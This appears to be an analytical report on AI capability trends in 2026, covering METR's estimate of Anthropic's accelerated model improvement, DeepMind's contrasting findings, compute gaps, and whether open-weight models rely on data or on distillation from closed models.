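Epoch's record score rose from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. No model had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, when the trend line stood at 164.5, but two months is too short to establish a slowdown. Anthropic's own index shows large gains after that.

So the slowdown had not arrived when expected. Ord's argument about reinforcement learning could still be right, because pretraining improved sharply in the same months, and better base models may have made up for a slowdown in reinforcement learning.

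DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.2 in April 2026, and a version released less than four months later, in August, scored 155.2. The two probably share a base model, as their names suggest, in which case the 6-point gain came from post-training alone. DeepSeek improved faster than the frontier over that period, possibly because it had more easy gains left than the leading American companies, or because it trained on the outputs of stronger models.

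The return on reinforcement learning seems better for the Grok models than in Ord's calculation. Grok 4 scored 7.8 points more than Grok 3, which has the same base model, and Epoch assumes that xAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning for Grok 4. Longer reasoning probably accounts for part of the gain. At the current rate of progress, a gain of this size takes about seven months. That is a good return if the extra reinforcement learning adds 9% to the training cost, but a much poorer one if it makes the cost 5.5 times as large.

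Ord's cost accounting is sound, but his slopes are less reliable. They are based on one mathematics test and one company's methods in 2024, and Khatri's team found that a better training recipe can raise both the efficiency of reinforcement learning and the maximum performance it can reach. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for safety reasons rather than for lack of results, so it evidently still expected a return.

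### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Better recipes come from research, and AI now does some of that research. METR made the most detailed outside study of AI's effect on this work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

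The investigators saw scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, and records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become. Mowshowitz reports that they also saw data on staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

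Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 Anthropic reported when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR's includes newer, unreleased internal models. METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow start would make any later rate look like a large acceleration.

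Epoch's public scores allow a crude check. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 22.4 points a year up to Fable 5, or by 18.0 if the end point is Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The later rate is therefore 1.4 to 1.7 times the earlier one. For OpenAI, the same calculation gives a ratio of 0.9 to 1.4, using GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 Pro as the first period and either GPT-5.5 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol as the final end point. End points are a noisy way to measure a trend, but the acceleration seems real for Anthropic and weaker elsewhere. METR likewise found a ratio of only 1.4 when it included every developer's models. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

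### The level of capability and its acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Compute still matters, but when it grows at a steady rate it adds the same amount to capability each year, so it can't explain why progress became faster.

In the data of Ho and colleagues, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year. Their formula attributes 0.25 points of that to growing training compute and 0.30 to better algorithms and data. If progress doubled to 1.10 points a year while training compute grew as before, compute would still contribute 0.25 points, which is nearly a quarter of the total but none of the increase. Algorithms and data would have to contribute 0.85 points, 2.8 times as much as before.

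### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI help accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls the figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's explanation of Claude Mythos Preview supports that. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credited the gains it could identify to human research. The same source names larger training compute as another likely cause. A single larger model is compatible with METR's finding, because compute can rise in steps without its long-run growth speeding up.

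Anthropic's staff report much larger effects on their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, in which the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that by October, users of the best internal model estimated about 12 times as much. METR treats these informal answers as very weak evidence. Employees answered quickly, and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

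Measured output has similar problems. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, one reader pointed out that if half of an engineer's time goes to work that code can't replace, faster coding can at most double the engineer's output. An eightfold rise would then mean that AI sped up the other work as well, or that much of the extra code matters little.

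Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

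These experiments need chips as well as ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

R&D compute here means the compute used to run experiments, which METR's finding about training compute does not cover. Doubling the rate of progress takes a 3.5-fold increase in labour if R&D compute stays fixed, but only a doubling of labour if R&D compute doubles too. In the second case, compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and labour for 55%. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, and that counting this lowers AI's share of the speed-up from 80% to less than half. This agrees with the figures above, since 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

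Anthropic's accounts partly fit this argument. Its total compute spending has been quadrupling each year, and the share spent on serving paying customers fell between 2025 and 2026, so spending on research probably grew faster than the total. But Tadepalli infers the growth in R&D compute from an incentive, and nobody has published the figures that would show it. How to divide the credit between AI help and compute also depends partly on definitions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could credit the chips' effect to either.

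The public can't settle the question from METR's report, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in a draft of about 100 pages, including analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no sign that a shortage of data, compute or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about these limits several times during the study and isn't confident in the result. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and useful to other developers.

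The redactions are weak evidence that METR exaggerated. Anthropic was about to sell shares and had called for the industry to slow down, so it had reasons both to welcome and to dislike a finding of rapid progress. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

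### Google DeepMind's different result

In October 2026, a month before METR published, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and more investment by the organisation.

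The two findings can both be right, because they concern different companies and different indexes. Google's public models show no acceleration either. On Epoch's index, Google's best score rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 153.1 in November 2025, but only to 157.1 by August 2026. The last score is from a model in the smaller Flash series, so it probably understates what Google could do. Another difference is that DeepMind assessed itself, while outsiders assessed Anthropic.

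Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, seemed to contradict the report a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have had newer results in mind. But AI help could also be a major factor in steady progress. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs more research effort every year to keep its pace, and AI may now supply the extra effort. AI could then have contributed a lot to DeepMind's level of capability even if progress had not visibly sped up.

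### The xAI comparison and Marcus's criticism

Training compute alone does not determine capability. By Epoch's estimate, xAI's Grok 4 is the largest known training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, yet its score of 146.9 in July 2025 was slightly below that of OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August, and Epoch estimates that its training used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Even the upper end of Epoch's range for GPT-5 is well below its estimate for Grok 4.

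Later Grok models did not close the gap. Grok 4.6 scored 156.2 in August 2026, a level OpenAI had reached in February. On 10 November, according to the International Business Times UK, Elon Musk said the then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, though he expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. His remark is useful because it goes against his interest, but it doesn't compare equal or known amounts of compute, since neither company has published a figure for those two models.

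The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus regards xAI and Meta as failed attempts to achieve intelligence by spending on compute and data. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, he cites Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right first time around" and calls a Meta model good but not great. He wants researchers to turn instead to systems that build explicit models of the world and combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

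These cases count against what Marcus calls pure scaling, the idea that spending more on compute and data is enough. But they don't show that a laboratory can lead without a lot of compute. The companies that beat xAI used better methods to train the same general kind of large neural network, and several did so with very large budgets.

Epoch's list of record holders supports the view that compute is necessary but not sufficient. All 23 models that set the two trends came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which were also the three laboratories with the most computing capacity at the end of 2025. Causation may run partly the other way, because good models bring in money to buy chips. xAI had the largest known training run but only about half of Anthropic's estimated total capacity and well under half of OpenAI's. It put an unusually large amount of compute into one model and had less left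 for experiments that might have improved it.

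## Whether open models rely more on data

The claim that open models rely more on data than closed ones can mean that developers of open-weight models train them on more tokens per parameter, that these developers use well-chosen or synthetic data to make up for having less compute, or that they train their models on the outputs of stronger closed models. People often cite evidence for one of these claims to support another, so it helps to test them separately.

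### Tokens per parameter

The claim about tokens is based mainly on a trend among open models. Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman found that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in these models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent models used roughly 400 tokens per parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Much of that growth comes from the switch to mixtures of experts. Epoch AI lists 15.6 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1 405B and 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, compared with 405 billion for the Llama model, so training tokens per active parameter rose from 39 to 400. Tokens per total parameter fell from 39 to 22.

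The problem is even clearer with two models from November 2026. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which are unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The team trained a dense model and a mixture of experts of similar total size on the same 22 trillion tokens, in the same order. The team reports that the mixture of experts matched the dense model or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. Yet the mixture of experts had seven times as many training tokens per active parameter.

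| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 | disclosed |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 13 trillion | 46 | 7 | rumoured |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 | disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 | disclosed |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 15 | disclosed |
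| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 670 | 21 | disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 113 | disclosed |
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion (2026) | 15.1 trillion | 640 | 40 | disclosed |
| K2-Horizon, 32 billion, dense (2026) | 22 trillion | 680 | 630 | disclosed |
| K2-Horizon, 36 billion, mixture of experts (2026) | 22 trillion | 4,700 | 590 | disclosed |

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about six times the Chinchilla amount of data, by a crude estimate that treats it as a dense model of 280 billion parameters. V4-Pro is a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Such a model performs better than a dense model of 49 billion parameters and worse than one of 1.6 trillion. The geometric mean of the two sizes is 280 billion, which gives 118 tokens per parameter. Counting all the parameters would put the training data at almost exactly the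 Chinchilla amount, and counting only the active ones would put it at 34 times that amount.

Closed laboratories publish neither their token counts nor their parameter counts, so nobody can compare their models with open ones on this measure. Patel and Han write that frontier models use up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, but they don't explain where the number comes from. That would be about 2,000 tokens per parameter, more than most of the open models in the table.

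Knowing a closed model's training compute wouldn't be enough to work out how much data it used, either. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 6ND rule implies about 740 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of 670, it implies about 130 billion active parameters and 86 trillion tokens. OpenAI could therefore have used half as much data as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, or more than twice as much.

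The best clue is OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The model has only 5.1 billion active parameters, so if all of that compute had gone to pretraining, OpenAI would have used 160 trillion tokens, counting repeated passes over the same text. The true number is lower because some of the compute went to reinforcement learning, but even half as many tokens would be more than twice what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. So gpt-oss-120b seems to be one of the most data-heavy open models, even though OpenAI is best known for closed models.

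Outsiders can't always calculate the ratio for open-weight models either. The *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists the token count of Grok-1 as undisclosed, although anyone can download the model. Moonshot and Alibaba haven't published token counts for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, two of the largest open models.

### The compute gap

Many open developers do have less compute than the leading laboratories, as the claim that they replace compute with data assumes. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho estimates that the leading laboratories have roughly ten times as much compute as many Chinese and open-model developers. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

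Estimates for single models give a similar ratio. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴. If the speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right, it used 11 to 16 times as much as these models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the American advantage in training compute is about 16-fold.

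Most of the leading open developers are Chinese, and American export controls limit which chips they can buy. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of how far Chinese chips can make up for this. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, that its computers draw 170 megawatts and that it cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, though the share would be 5% if Colossus 2 has the 1.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch gives elsewhere.

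Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains how Epoch arrived at the figure. Researchers counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat these could remove, and inferred the electric power from that. They checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators. They then used Huawei's chip sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation, to estimate that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. By Huawei's figures, a 910C has about 76% of the performance of an H100.

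Huawei is held back more by a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need than by electricity. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. By then, Nvidia should also get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would leave Huawei producing about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Horinger is a poor guide to how much compute DeepSeek or Moonshot can use, however, because Chinese companies also import chips, smuggle them and rent them abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the Institute for Progress's estimate that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, of which Horinger would be less than 2%. About 1 million of them are in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely, and the institute expects that number to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

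The gap also depends on which companies publish their models at the time. Meta had plenty of compute when it released the Llama models, and Amazon has plenty now. Ho notes that Meta has moved towards closed models, and that Baidu gave up its commitment to them with ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek-R1 came out.

### Better data in place of compute

A developer short of compute has a strong incentive to improve its data, but better data narrows the gap only if competitors with more compute don't make the same improvements. If both adopt a method that makes training twice as efficient, a tenfold gap between them remains tenfold. Ho applies this reasoning to every explanation of how open developers keep up.

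Moonshot AI reports a 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3. This isn't enough to show that open models rely more on data, because the figure combines the effects of data and design, and Anthropic and OpenAI may have improved at least as much over the same year.

*Kimi K2* reports compute savings that came from a change in model design rather than data. Moonshot kept the number of experts used per token at 8 and varied the total. Small models with 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much compute as those with 384 to reach the same loss. Those with 256, the number in DeepSeek-V3, needed 1.15 times as much.

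Moonshot did work hard on its data too. Training on the same text many times gives shrinking returns, so the company had a language model rewrite documents in different styles and from different points of view. The software split long documents into pieces, rewrote each piece in context and joined the results, and another step checked that the meaning had survived. Moonshot tested the method on an early version of Kimi K2, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

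- ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% correct answers
- ten passes over one rewritten version gave 27.4%
- a single pass over ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%

In the actual training run, Moonshot rewrote each collection at most twice. It warned that rewriting on a larger scale could introduce factual errors.

Moonshot says it did this work because good human text is scarce, but that scarcity affects closed laboratories at least as much. A developer with ten times the compute needs more text to use it well and will run out sooner. If scarcity drives the use of synthetic data, the richest companies should use the most.

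K2-Horizon offers the clearest view of an open developer's data because the team released both the pretraining data and the software that produced it. The software generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, including worked solutions to math problems, reasoning about code, and rewritten text. These would make up 45% of the 22-trillion-token collection if all of them were included. In the team's tests, the largest K2-Horizon model came first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks against four open-weight models released at about the same time. Its main weakness was expert-level science. Synthetic data can therefore make up a large part of pretraining without ruining a model.

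The team chose its data mixture by predicting how each candidate would score at full scale, instead of simply picking the data that worked best in small experiments. This led it to use more ordinary web text, which fits the finding by Mohri and colleagues that larger models do better without strict filtering. It is another reason to doubt that the largest open models gain as much from data as Patel and Han's small ones did.

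K2-Horizon also shows how much design can contribute when the data stays the same. The mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh as many parameters per token as the dense model, so it needed roughly a seventh of the training compute to get nearly the same results. That reduction is larger than the 2.5-fold gain Moonshot reports for Kimi K3, but it is measured against a dense model, an inefficient baseline that few large developers still use.

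Closed laboratories also spend on data, though outsiders don't know how much. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI uses some of its research compute to generate synthetic data, and Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Opus for the same purpose, if SemiAnalysis is right. Ho thinks richer laboratories are, if anything, more likely to find improvements first, because testing ideas takes a lot of compute and because they pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

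Open developers rely heavily on selected and synthetic data, but there is no good evidence that they rely on it more than closed developers. They appear to rely on it more partly because only they publish their methods.

### Two kinds of distillation

Training on the outputs of stronger models could pass Ho's test, because a frontier developer has no stronger model to learn from. But "distillation" refers to two practices that are largely unrelated in this dispute.

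A developer can distil its own models, as DeepSeek did when it combined the specialist models behind V4 into one. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the method on-policy distillation, which means that the student learns from answers it has written itself. At each position in an answer, the training software compares the probabilities that the student and a teacher give to every token in the vocabulary. The loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

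loss = Σ s(x) × ln( s(x) / t(x) ), summed over all tokens x,

where s is the student's probability and t the teacher's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that token adds 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15, to the loss. The student therefore learns to avoid choices that the teacher considers unlikely. DeepSeek paid for the specialists itself, so this kind of distillation is no evidence that it depends on anyone else.

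A developer can also distil a rival's model by sending it many questions and training on the replies. A commercial service usually returns only text, so the developer can't see all of the teacher's probabilities or calculate the loss above. Ho points out that distillation originally required those probabilities, so the popular use of the word is inaccurate. Training on text alone still works and needs little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens.

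### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said the three companies had created more than 24,000 fake accounts and generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 3.4 million of them by Moonshot. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

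Assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, Ho calculates that Moonshot would have collected about 34 billion tokens and MiniMax 100 billion. Both amounts are far more than DeepSeek needed to distil R1. But Moonshot's 34 billion is only about 0.2% of the 15 trillion tokens it used to turn Kimi K2 into K2.5. So if distillation made a difference, it did so by improving post-training rather than by adding much data.

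The US government made a more specific accusation on 22 July, six days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, through an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had obtained servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. Hamit (2026) reported the next day, in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, that Moonshot had not publicly responded. China's government had rejected earlier accusations of this kind, and Heffernan reports that its embassy called those against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

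Kratsios published no evidence. TAG24's *White House accuses Chinese AI startup of stealing Anthropic model* reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. He didn't explain what the watermarks were. The public evidence comes mostly from K3's replies. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

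This suggests that Moonshot trained K3 on text written by Claude, but it doesn't show how Moonshot obtained the text or how much K3 learned from it. Claude's replies are common on the web, so any developer that collects web pages will pick some up. Ho mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models may have been trained on text from DeepSeek's models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, only weeks before K3 appeared, so Moonshot could have used it only near the end of post-training. Experts whom Hamit cites doubt that it could have been the main source of K3's abilities. The exchanges that Anthropic reported in February involved older Claude models and would have been available much earlier.

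K3's test results also suggest that it learned from more than one source. In Moonshot AI's comparison, K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, and Fable 5 scored 84.6. A model that only imitated Fable would be unlikely to beat it. K3 did worse than Fable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 43.5 to Fable's 53.3. The comparison is slightly unfair to Fable, because an older Claude model may have answered the requests that Fable refused.

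### What distillation is worth

Ho's best guess is that distilling a stronger model cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. The gains on single tests can be much larger. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the distilled models matched or beat models with hundreds of times more pretraining compute on a test of school mathematics, but on hard science questions the gain was equivalent to only several times more compute.

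There is little evidence that distillation brings broader gains. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large ones they learned from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. The small models do worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

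Smaller student models also learn less. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, while its distilled versions scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. A model that has to act in many different environments can't learn everything by imitation and also needs to practise in them, so open developers still have to build their own reinforcement learning systems.

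The Institute for Progress attributes a larger share to distillation. According to Heffernan's account of its study, a 16-fold advantage in training compute should put American models about 13 months ahead, but their actual lead on Epoch's index is about 6.5 months, and the study attributes the difference to distillation by Chinese laboratories. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the compute advantage, half the lead corresponds to a 4-fold advantage instead of a 16-fold one. Distillation would then have the same effect as about 4 times as much compute, which agrees with Ho's "several-fold".

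The agreement is less impressive if the institute reached its figure by attributing all of the missing 6.5 months to distillation, because published research, hired staff and better engineering could also have shortened the lead. ServerNews' account of the same study calls distillation only one of the key factors. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, argues that distillation shortens the expensive last step from a strong base model to a near-frontier product, and that this explains much of the Chinese advantage over American open models but not all of China's success.

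### How far behind open models are

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about three months to ten, partly because they measure the lag differently. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) takes an open model's score and finds the first closed model that reached it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues for SemiAnalysis, takes a leading closed model and measures how long it was until an open one beat it. *How far behind are open models* compares benchmarks with public questions to benchmarks with secret ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate for cyber abilities by the UK's AI Security Institute.

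| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | general capability, GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | agent tasks | 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5, 6 for GPT-5.2 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
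| *How far behind are open models* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | cyber abilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | understanding photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months |

The shortest estimates of the lag come from general indexes and public benchmarks, and they are probably too low because developers can train for tests whose questions they know. Cloutier and colleagues say that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, but that they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

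Measuring the lag by when a closed model first reached an open model's score also doesn't show how far ahead the best closed model is now. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, matching GPT-5.4, which was then 3.4 months old, but Fable 5 already scored 60. Epoch's figures have the same problem. Its average lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart.

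In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated a longer lag, saying China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks ten weeks later. But a joint American and British assessment that Heffernan cites found K3 well below the newest American models in cyber abilities, so Amodei's estimate may have been about right for the skills he meant.

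The lag gives a rough idea of how much open developers must gain from something other than compute. Suppose, as the Institute for Progress does, that a 16-fold compute disadvantage would by itself cause a lag of 13 months. For an actual lag of t months, the extra efficiency they need is

16^(1 − t/13)

This is 6.8-fold for a lag of four months, 4-fold for 6.5 months and 2.3-fold for nine months. If the private benchmarks are more reliable, there is much less to explain, and distillation at the low end of Ho's range would be enough to account for it.

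Changes in the lag between open and closed models are better explained by open developers learning from the frontier than by an independent advantage in data. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed laboratory pulls ahead with a new method, and others work out what it did and catch up. For example, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched the first version of OpenAI's o1 eight and a half months after o1 came out, but by then OpenAI and Google had released newer models. Better data alone would not readily explain why the lag grows after each new method and shrinks as the method spreads.

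Cloutier and colleagues also conclude that the time open models need to catch up halves with each cycle, but this is less certain. Their latest figure is 4.8 months, for catching up with Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests, and open models needed 6 months to beat it.

A developer can learn from the frontier without distillation, by copying a method after reading about it or just from knowing that it works. Epoch guesses that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1. The estimates in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggest that any developer, open or closed, needs far less compute to reach a level that someone else has already reached.

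If closed laboratories stopped selling access to their strongest models, open developers who depend on distillation would fall further behind, but those who mainly copy methods could keep up almost as well as before.
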